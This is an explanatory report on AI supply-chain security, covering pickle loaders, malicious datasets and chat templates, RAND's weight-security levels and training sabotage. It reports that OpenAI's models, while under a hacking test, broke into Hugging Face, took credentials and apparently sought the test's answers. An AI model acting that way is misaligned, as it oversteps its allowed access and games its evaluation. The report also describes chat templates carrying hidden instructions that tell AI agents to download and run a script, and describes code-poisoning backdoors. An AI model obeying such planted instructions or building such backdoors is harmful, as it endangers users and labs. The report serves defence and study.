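Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a similar problem. A Keras file describes a model's structure in plain text, and a setting called safe mode is supposed to stop the file from running code. Researchers disclosed a way around it in early 2025. Later that year, in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reported six previously unknown flaws in loaders that their developers promoted as secure, including Keras. Their survey of people who work with machine learning found that reassuring names and documentation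 made users trust these settings more than the evidence justified.

### How many models still need pickle?

Kellas and colleagues measured pickle use on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last measurement in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle. Downloads of pickled models were still rising, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles.

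Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3%, among popular repositories created between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues included older repositories and judged formats by file names, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones and checked that the files were pickles. The gap probably reflects a move away from pickle among new models, while many older models remain in use. Some of the new pickles came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

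Not every pickle file needs the risky features. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of the 1,426 (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that weights-only loading forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries turn off weights-only loading so that their models will load, and their users may never know.

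Flagged models also spread beyond the hub. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names, about 22%, in 5,040 repositories. Developers had used 136 of the models as the starting point for 419 new ones, and 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face referred to flagged models.

These figures measure how often models are reused, not how many are infected. The model that appeared most often was a test file from Hugging Face, and the flagged model with the most adapted versions was Ultralytics' YOLO11. The findings about developers' habits are more worrying. In 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. Some developers had also switched on the setting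 that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

### PickleBall's more flexible rules

Weights-only loading uses one list of trusted functions for every model, so it rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to create a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to determine which functions a genuine model needs, then blocks the rest during loading. In their tests, preparing the list took under 30 seconds for each library, and loading was typically about 2% slower.

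PickleBall and weights-only loading each blocked all 84 malicious models in a test. Of these models, 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face and two were the researchers' own. Of 252 ordinary models from 16 libraries, PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) and weights-only loading loaded 157 (62.3%).

YOLO models account for most of PickleBall's failures. It loaded 19 of the 63 YOLO models, compared with 182 of the 189 others (96%). The YOLO failures were partly due to files that use inconsistent names for the same function. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them, so not every user could simply switch it on yet. PickleBall does not detect harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights, and the researchers could not rule out that an attacker might misuse the functions it allows.

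### Could a malicious model reach a frontier lab?

A frontier lab trains its main models itself, so it doesn't need to download them from a hub. An intruder might tamper with the checkpoints the lab saves during training, but that would be sabotage by someone who already had access to the lab's systems.

Labs load other people's models to compare competitors' models with their own and to study them in research. They can also use small specialist models to transcribe speech, label images or filter training data. The risk is probably lowest for comparisons, because the best-known open language models, such as Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, come as safetensors files. However, Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of all three that included an extra pickle file storing training settings.

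Data work may be more exposed. In Kellas and colleagues' test, the libraries whose models failed weights-only loading were flair (which finds names in text), PyAnnote (which processes speech) and two generations of YOLO. A team preparing text, audio or images might want tools like these. A malicious model file loaded for this work could steal any credentials on the machine, much as the LiteLLM malware did.

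The notices that OpenAI and Mistral published in 2026 were about software packages, not model files. The fake models of 2026 also depended on fooling individual users, so they would be more likely to affect scattered people than several labs at once.

Hijacking a genuine, popular model would be a more serious shared risk, because several labs might load the same file by name. Attackers might already have some of the access they would need. During 2025, JFrog found 524 Hugging Face access tokens exposed in public software packages and similar files, and 454 still worked. Such a token can let its holder change an account's models. An intruder could also break into Hugging Face itself, as OpenAI's agents did.

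The damage would depend on how each lab loads the file. Up-to-date PyTorch would normally refuse to load a pickle that called a forbidden function, unless a library had turned that protection off. The protection would not help a researcher who had allowed Python scripts supplied with the model to run. Labs that had kept an earlier copy of the file would be unaffected, but any that downloaded the altered version might keep loading it long after Hugging Face had removed it.

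## Can datasets, tokenizers and templates carry an attack?

A downloaded model usually comes with a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Datasets for training or testing models come from the same hubs. Software acts on the contents of all three, even though they look like data or settings. In 2026 intruders used a dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and attackers used chat templates to try to run commands on users' computers.

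### When loading a dataset runs code

Many older datasets on Hugging Face had files in unusual formats or on several websites, so their uploaders often supplied a loading script, a short Python program that fetched the files and put them in order. When someone loaded such a dataset with Hugging Face's datasets library, the script ran with that person's permissions. The danger was the same as with a pickled model, although a Python script is easier to read than a pickle.

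Hugging Face first required users' explicit permission to run these scripts, then dropped support for them in version 4.0 of the library, in July 2025. That protects people who update, but a team that keeps an older version, perhaps because a lock file pins it, can still run the scripts.

A dataset without a script can still have a configuration, which is a list of settings that describe which files belong to it and how to read them. The loader follows these settings even though a stranger wrote them. If the configuration includes settings that the loader's developers did not foresee, it can make the loader do things they never intended.

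### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes the datasets people upload, for example so that visitors can search them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had abused two weaknesses in this process, and described both as ways to run code.

The company's later technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more exact. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first weakness only let the intruder read files. The dataset referred to files on the server processing it, and the loader returned their contents, including passwords and access tokens. The second weakness let the intruder run commands on the server, because the loader treated text from the dataset's configuration as a template, a document with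 blanks for a program to fill in. The template language was Jinja2, which PyTorch also depends on.

From that server, the intruder collected credentials for cloud services and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of machines that work together. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an independent summary of both companies' accounts, adds that the intruder reached an internal database, a small set of source code repositories and a store of 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys.

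The first recovered action dates from 9 July. The intruder entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long this took. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face. In its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability, had carried out the intrusion.

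Investigators at Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines and used it to decipher most of the intruder's encrypted commands.

Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (the web applications it hosts). It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The intruder did read some search records and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking test.

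These findings are good evidence that no malicious file reached the hub's users, but weaker evidence that one could not have. The intruder obtained permission to change things as well as read them. Hugging Face believes it wanted the answers to the test, so it seems to have had little interest in changing anything. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). An intruder who wanted to plant malware in popular models might have used the same access to do so.

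Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and should protect it as carefully as a build server. This advice applies to frontier labs, which process very large amounts of other people's data. A malicious dataset poses little risk to a lab that reads only plain tables on machines that hold no useful credentials, but much more to a lab whose data servers can reach its model storage. The labs don't say in their public notices which arrangement they use.

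### Tokenizers

Language models work on numbers, so a tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It might split "unlocked" into "un", "lock" and "ed". It then looks up the number for each piece in a table called the vocabulary, and uses the same table to turn the model's output back into text. The model learned during training what each number stands for, so its weights are useful only with the right vocabulary.

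A tokenizer's vocabulary contains no instructions, and opening one does not normally run any code. But all text entering or leaving the model passes through it. Someone who changed the vocabulary could alter what the model receives or what the user sees without touching the weights, so a digital fingerprint of the weights file would still match. Comparing the vocabulary with the developer's original would reveal the change.

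A tokenizer can carry ordinary malicious code as well. Some models need an unusual tokenizer, so their repositories include a Python program for it. Loading the tokenizer runs that program if the user has allowed the repository to run its own code. The fake Llama model relied on the same permission in November 2026.

Frontier labs have little reason to download a vocabulary for their main models, because choosing one is part of designing the model. They are more likely to share the software that applies it. For example, vLLM requires Mistral's mistral_common, which includes the company's tokenizers. A hijacked release of such a package could run code directly, so an attacker would not need to alter a vocabulary.

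### Chat templates

A model receives a chat as one long piece of text, although it looks like a series of separate messages. Before every reply, the chat template assembles that text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, and adds markers to distinguish them.

Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, because they need some logic, such as including a list of tools only if the user has switched tools on. An attacker can use the same logic to add an instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain phrase. The user never sees the added text, but the model receives it as part of the conversation.

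Düzgün, whose scan of Hugging Face found the malicious GGUF models, explains that the programs people use to run GGUF models at home generally process templates in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so the template cannot start another program itself. A malicious chat template therefore usually has to work indirectly, by changing what the model writes, and does harm only if a person or an AI agent acts on the result. The template in the July intrusion was not confined to a restricted engine.

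The security firm Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that instructions can be hidden in GGUF templates. A later study tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. According to Düzgün, some of the study's hidden instructions stayed inactive until a chosen phrase appeared, and others took over an agent's use of its tools.

Reading a template is enough to find such an instruction, but Pillar Security argues that people do not yet treat templates as code that needs a security review. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, from more than 2,500 accounts, and nearly all of them had a template. Most of these templates are probably copies, since Pillar Security puts the number of models with distinct templates at around 2,600. A hub could therefore review them all without enormous effort, although it would have to check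 a template again whenever its owner changed it.

Choosing a safer file format does not remove this risk. Düzgün notes that models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, stored in a separate file. A lab that refuses pickle files therefore still receives outsiders' templates when it downloads their models. A changed template would most likely mislead a lab's comparisons by making a competitor's model look better or worse than it is.

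### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

Düzgün's scan on 26 November examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The five malicious models came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

One account published two of the models, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained a hidden trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The template made the model begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would have started the trojan. It could steal passwords saved in web browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

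The owner uploaded both models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who reviewed them on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the models before the change have the trojan on their computers but not the instruction that would start it. The same account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release.

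The second account published three identical models, which had 482 downloads. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a false instruction for AI agents. It directed any agent with permission to run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the number of infected computers is unknown. It was probably far lower. According to ThreatRoundup, loading the files did nothing by itself. The user had to run a strange command, or an agent with permission to run commands had to be using a model that obeyed the instruction.

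Five models out of 3.27 million repositories is a tiny share, though the scan captured the hub on a single day and missed any malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed. Detection is a greater concern. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files, and KIberblick advises readers not to rely on the hub's virus scan.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day KIberblick found an exact copy of one of the files on Ollama, another popular source of models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a file from one hub does not remove it from others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

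The two attackers were probably aiming at hobbyists. They advertised all five models as versions with the safety restrictions removed, and such versions usually come from third parties rather than the original developer. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub held more than 6,500 models labeled this way in July. Safety researchers at a lab might download one to study it, but a lab's coding agents normally run on the lab's own models and templates, so the instruction for agents would not reach them.

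### The hub as a shared dependency

People often rely on popularity when choosing a model from a hub, and attackers can fake it. In May 2026, the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with a download count that was probably inflated.

The best evidence for this is the page's 667 "likes". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that 657 of them came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, which suggests that a program created the accounts. Someone who faked the likes would have had the same reason to fake the downloads, but HiddenLayer could not inspect individual downloads this way, and the number of real ones is unknown.

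HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malicious code on another account, all uploaded on 24 April. The campaign had therefore been on the hub for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer identified the fake OpenAI model. The malware worked only on Windows, so it could have infected an employee's laptop but not the Linux servers usually used to train large models.

Like a package registry, a hub normally supplies the newest version of a model or dataset unless the user asks for a particular one. When an owner changes a file, as the attacker did with the two templates in November, everyone who then downloads the newest version receives the change, which makes the owner's account a single point of failure.

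Hugging Face also publishes software, such as the datasets library that researchers install from PyPI. During the July intrusion, the agents got into some of the company's source code repositories as well as the systems that process datasets. If they had published an altered package, it would have been a release hijack like those of LiteLLM, in software that several labs may use. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised change had reached any published package.

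Stokel-Walker mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which puts the hub under the same owner as CUDA, NCCL and the container images that many AI teams start from. Nvidia can spend more on security than Hugging Face could alone, but an intruder inside Nvidia might now have a route to the hub as well as to the software that runs on the chips.

A lab that keeps its own copies of the files it uses still needs an account to publish models on the Hugging Face hub, as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral do. After the July intrusion, the company advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which gave competing labs the same security task in the same week.

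## Could a poisoned dependency expose model weights?

The credential stealers hidden in LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning collected passwords and keys, which are tiny files. A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, and a careful lab keeps them on servers that a developer's laptop cannot read directly, so malicious code on a laptop or build server would need several more steps to reach them. It would need far fewer if it ran inside a training or serving program, which has already loaded the weights.

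### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, interviewed just over 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for a 2024 study of weight theft. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Several involve outside software, and RAND gives the torchtriton attack on PyTorch as a real example.

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers a system could probably hold off. Its benchmark for each level lists the measures RAND considers the minimum, including those from the levels below.

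| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of outside software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Keep an inventory of all installed software; use as little outside code as possible near the weights; hold suppliers who could reach sensitive material to the lab's own standard |
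| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run only reviewed programs on machines with access; require a trustworthy build record for all software; check the full tree of dependencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software written in-house or vouched for by an extremely reliable source, such as national security agencies |

SL4 demands much more of shared software than lower levels do. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review at that level because they have so many dependencies. Securing them or writing replacements would take a lab a very large effort.

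SL4 requires a build record that follows a standard called SLSA. The record documents how a publisher built a program, but RAND warns that it does not rule out malicious source code or cover the program's dependencies. LiteLLM's own pipeline built the malicious October release, so such a record might have looked normal.

RAND also asks for faster updates at higher security levels. At SL1, a lab has two weeks to install updates on its devices. At SL3, it has two days to install critical security fixes on personal devices and a week on production systems. Quick updates fix known vulnerabilities, but they can also install a hijacked release. A lab that delays installing new packages would have to install urgent fixes sooner.

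In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an undated overview, a group called the SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The overview adds that most known frontier models from China have public weights, so those weights don't need to be stolen.

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker noted that nobody had stated this publicly. If the guess is right, most labs have not reached the level at which RAND expects them to check every dependency.

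### From a laptop to the weights

Under RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and above, weights are kept off laptops and other local devices, so malware on a developer's machine has to use that developer's access to reach them. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weight files directly. Most would use a program that runs the model and returns the results, so an intruder with one of their logins could use the model but not copy its weights.

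RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought this limit was unnecessary or impractical.

Separate networks are another barrier. SL3 requires dedicated machines for the weights, and SL4 puts them in a physically separate setup with a few tightly managed connections. This makes a password stolen from a laptop much less useful, but it does less to keep malicious code out, because a lab still has to bring software into the protected area and a poisoned dependency could enter as part of an approved program. The code would then have trouble sending anything out.

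Many labs also require a second person to approve sensitive actions. But the attacker who hijacked LiteLLM in October got past such a rule with two engineers' stolen tokens. Approval by two people is a much stronger barrier if it requires something that malware cannot copy, such as a physical security key. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes take effect in the code that controls access to the weights. With that delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could no longer propose and approve a change overnight.

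All these barriers work best when the malicious code starts without access to the weights. They would do little to stop a hijacked framework, or a package running alongside it, because that code already has access.

At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the code that touches the weights small and using as little outside code in it as possible. According to RAND, many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, would also break SL3's separate limits on staff access to the weights, because they give full access. Once malicious code is inside a program with full access, the main remaining barrier is a limit on how much data can leave.

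### How long would a copy take?

Model weights are among the few secrets whose size makes them hard to steal. But copying a one-terabyte model over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes.

In one of RAND's examples for SL3, a server that holds the weights can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. (RAND gives this as about 100 bits a second, but probably meant bytes.) At that rate, sending one terabyte would take about 285 years.

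Stealing a useful copy could take less than 285 years, because a thief might not need every weight in full. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and part of a model might be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. For the one-terabyte model, a tenfold reduction cuts the time to about 28 years, which still gives the lab plenty of time to notice.

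The limit has to apply to the total leaving the protected area. Another RAND example gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month and caps the number of accounts at 50. Together, those accounts could send out the reduced 100 gigabytes in two months. One researcher's account is unlikely to be a serious risk under this rule, but a bad release of a package that all 50 researchers use could compromise many accounts at once, so their quotas are not independent protections. RAND's suggested overall cap of 1% of the weights' size a year, or 10 gigabytes for this model, would deal with the problem if the lab enforced it across all the accounts.

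Output limits are harder to apply to the servers that answer customers, because those servers have to send data out. RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests that total output across all of a protected setup's connections should not exceed about 5% of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or around 400 tokens of text a second, and a busy service produces far more. RAND says the threshold needs more research. Some of its experts considered limits of this kind extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

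In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that store its model weights. The limits let it block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying a model. Anthropic expected them to become strict enough "over time" that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to finish copying a model before being caught. They were evidently not that strict yet. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

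These limits do little to stop credential theft. A private SSH key is usually smaller than four kilobytes and would pass through RAND's 400-kilobyte limit in well under a minute.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic is one example of a lab that has turned security levels into commitments. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. The plans included an inventory of all software used in development, a scan of every incoming package, and a requirement that packages carry a record of their origin.

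Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the accompanying report, Anthropic names supply-chain attacks, including compromised software libraries, as one of six main threats. It lists dependency scanning and package verification among its defences but describes them only in outline. Employees can get temporary access to the weights only with a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Cloud partners that run Anthropic's models must apply equivalent controls.

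ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorist organisations and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. This last exclusion applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state until Anthropic widened it on 14 May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect.

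ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as cybercrime groups. The difference matters for poisoned dependencies because malware on an employee's machine can act with that employee's access. RAND points out that measures against insiders also protect against outsiders posing as them. ASL-3's scope would still include a criminal who used a hijacked package this way, but not a government that did so to attack Anthropic.

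In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections or replace them with stronger ones. Separately, it recommends that all frontier developers guard against opportunistic theft, for example by centrally controlling third-party applications and software updates.

Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for more dangerous capabilities, such as AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or AI that could automate research at a leading lab. But it does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has instead started ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers.

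Besides tightening access to its weights, a lab that closely followed RAND's version of SL4 would have to either get frameworks such as PyTorch and their dependencies through a strict review or stop using them on machines with access to the weights. Anthropic's recommendation, taken literally, would therefore change a good deal of the software that frontier labs share.

### ShadowRay

Attackers can also take over machine-learning software that is already running, without publishing a malicious package. One example is Ray, which spreads work across a cluster of machines. Its developers assumed clusters would run on trusted private networks, so they did not require a login. Many operators left their clusters reachable from the internet, and attackers used them to run their own programs.

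The security firm Oligo called this campaign ShadowRay. Its first wave lasted from September 2023 to March 2024. According to RAND's summary of Oligo's findings, the weakness let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Oligo found a new wave of attacks in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers seized powerful clusters and turned them into a network that spread the attack further. They exploited the same weakness, which Ray's developers had not patched because they regarded the open design as intentional. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, more than 230,000 Ray servers were then reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first wave. Attackers may have entered far fewer than that.

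The clearest loss in the 2025 wave of attacks was computing power. BeyondMachines reports that Oligo also observed attackers stealing data and credentials and using captured machines to flood other targets with traffic. The stolen data may have included companies' own models, but these findings are not evidence that anyone copied a frontier lab's weights.

The victims could have been running unaltered copies of Ray. Scanning packages or waiting a week before installing them would not have helped, because the problem was that the operators had left Ray reachable from the internet. A lab that keeps Ray on an internal network avoids that exposure, but Ray's design still trusts every machine on the network. One laptop infected through a poisoned package could therefore put a cluster at risk unless the lab adds its own controls.

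### Has anyone stolen weights through a dependency?

OpenAI and Mistral, the two frontier labs that have confirmed infections through shared packages, have not reported any theft of weights. Models have leaked without malicious software, however. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked beyond recovery and thought a second might count as well, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

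The lack of a disclosed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice. RAND reports that most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A criminal might expose the theft by trying to sell the weights, but a government could use them quietly.

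Credential theft is a serious risk to weights even when the malware never touches them. The credentials stolen from OpenAI's code repositories in May might have given the attackers access to other systems if the company had been slow to replace them. Stolen keys can also stay valid for months after an infection ends, giving an intruder time to look for an account that can access the weights.

Someone with a stolen key can also use a model without having its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may be the same incident as the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview that month. The contractors could use that model for roughly two weeks without the filters that normally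 block dangerous biological requests. No weights left the company, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have ended their access.

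## Could a poisoned dependency corrupt training?

Malicious code in a training program can change what the model learns, so it can do harm even without copying the weights. No lab or investigator has publicly reported a hijacked package that altered a model's training this way. The evidence on whether this is possible comes from academic experiments, a dispute over an intern's interference with training at the Chinese company ByteDance, and accidental errors in widely used software.

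### Where software can change a model

In each training step, a framework measures the model's error, called the loss, and computes the gradient, which determines how each weight should change. Developers choose the data and the model's design, but a software fault could produce a different model from the same data and design.

The loss is the most direct place to interfere, because training adjusts the weights to lower it. If code adds a second goal to the loss, the model learns that goal as well. Gradient handling also matters, because the software adds up gradients from many chips and passes them to the optimiser, the code that updates the weights. A mistake in the adding can give some examples too much influence.

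A fault in a lower-level compiler such as Triton or XLA can make a chip compute something other than what a program's source code specifies, and reading that code would not reveal the fault. Long training runs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can restart. Restarting from an altered checkpoint would affect all the training that followed. Loading a checkpoint in some formats, such as pickle, can also run code.

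### Experiments with poisoned code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied interference with the loss in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. For example, an image classifier might work normally except that it gives any picture with a certain mark a label the attacker chose.

The attacker in this study plants code in a library and is "blind" afterwards, unable to see the training data, the running program or the finished model. The researchers' prototype created its own altered examples while the program calculated the loss, so inspecting the stored dataset would not have revealed the attack. Blindness still makes the attack harder, because the right balance between the model's normal task and the hidden one depends on the data and the model, so the attacker cannot set it in advance.

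Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that inspecting the source code can reveal this kind of backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, says that code that calculates the loss is hard to audit and test in practice. It also rates code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because it tampers with low-level code that many projects use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments used models far smaller than today's, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work on a frontier model.

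Some newer research covers the software around a finished model. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) examined wrappers (the code that assembles a prompt and formats the answer) and the settings files that wrappers read. They tested fifteen text and image-and-text systems, some with public weights, and did not change any model's weights or training data.

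The researchers compared an untouched system with three altered ones. A change to the wrapper alone or to the settings alone was easy to detect. A change that took effect only when both files were present was much harder to find by inspecting one file at a time. That change could only alter answers the model had already produced.

A tampered wrapper that alters a model's answers does not corrupt that model's training, and a check of its weights would correctly find nothing wrong. It could still affect the training of other models, because labs use some models' answers to grade or teach others. If a lab collected those answers through the wrapper, the next model might learn from the altered text.

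### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumours spread on WeChat, TikTok's owner ByteDance said that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project (Tech.co, *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*). ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August. It said the interference had not affected its online services or other commercial projects, and that the rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses in the millions were exaggerated (Wu, 2024, *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*).

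According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese news report, ByteDance told its staff in an internal notice of 5 November that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared out resources. In June and July he had written and altered code to attack the team's training runs, which wasted resources.

ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the request for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. Tian accepts that he interfered with training. Accounts of the ruling include no findings on which code he changed, so those details come from the press and the people involved.

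Wu cites a 2024 report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a weakness connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into ByteDance's shared models. Two much fuller, conflicting accounts appeared in October 2026.

In a podcast, Tian denied having "poisoned" anything. He said he had asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the training jobs of one fellow intern, who had been shutting down other people's jobs. By his account, he used it about five times in about ten days and did not touch anyone else's experiments.

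Former colleagues answered with a long statement, which 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares with Tian's version and ByteDance's notice. The colleagues say the sabotage began in March 2024 and affected two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. They allege that Tian altered the copy of PyTorch installed on the training machines, including the parts that handle data loading and weight updates, and that he used saved checkpoints to get back into the machines and made the damage look like random faults.

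According to the colleagues, LlamaGen's problems ended when its author downloaded a fresh copy of a text-processing model from Hugging Face, though nobody worked out at the time why that helped. Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. On 30 July, someone happened to notice strange code in PyTorch's data loader on one machine. Apart from the machine's owner, only Tian had logged in to it. The colleagues say he had been attending the team's debugging meetings.

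The colleagues' account is detailed and partly checkable. Five people signed it, including LlamaGen's first author and two joint first authors of Goku, and it includes code excerpts. But it is one side's account, and 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) cautions that the original evidence and the courts will have to settle the matter. The account also conflicts with ByteDance's version, which covers two months and one research project. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, and the colleagues, who lost months of work, may have had reason to stress it.

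Nobody alleges that the public releases of PyTorch were affected, and Tian was an insider who already had access to the machines. But if the colleagues are right, altered framework code disrupted training for more than four months while a team of specialists searched for the cause. The team knew throughout that something was wrong because runs crashed and the loss jumped. Sabotage that only made a model slightly worse would not have produced those signs.

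### An averaging error in training libraries

Accidental errors are better evidence of how long a fault can go unnoticed. One involved gradient accumulation, a common way to save memory. When a large batch of examples doesn't fit on a chip, the software splits it into smaller ones and adds up their gradients before it updates the weights. In the example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four batches of 8 stand in for one batch of 32.

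The result should be the same as for the full batch, but several training libraries averaged the loss incorrectly. Suppose one small batch contains 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another contains 900 with an average loss of 2. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is 2.1. The libraries instead took the average of 3 and 2, which is 2.5, so the 100 tokens had as much influence as the other 900.

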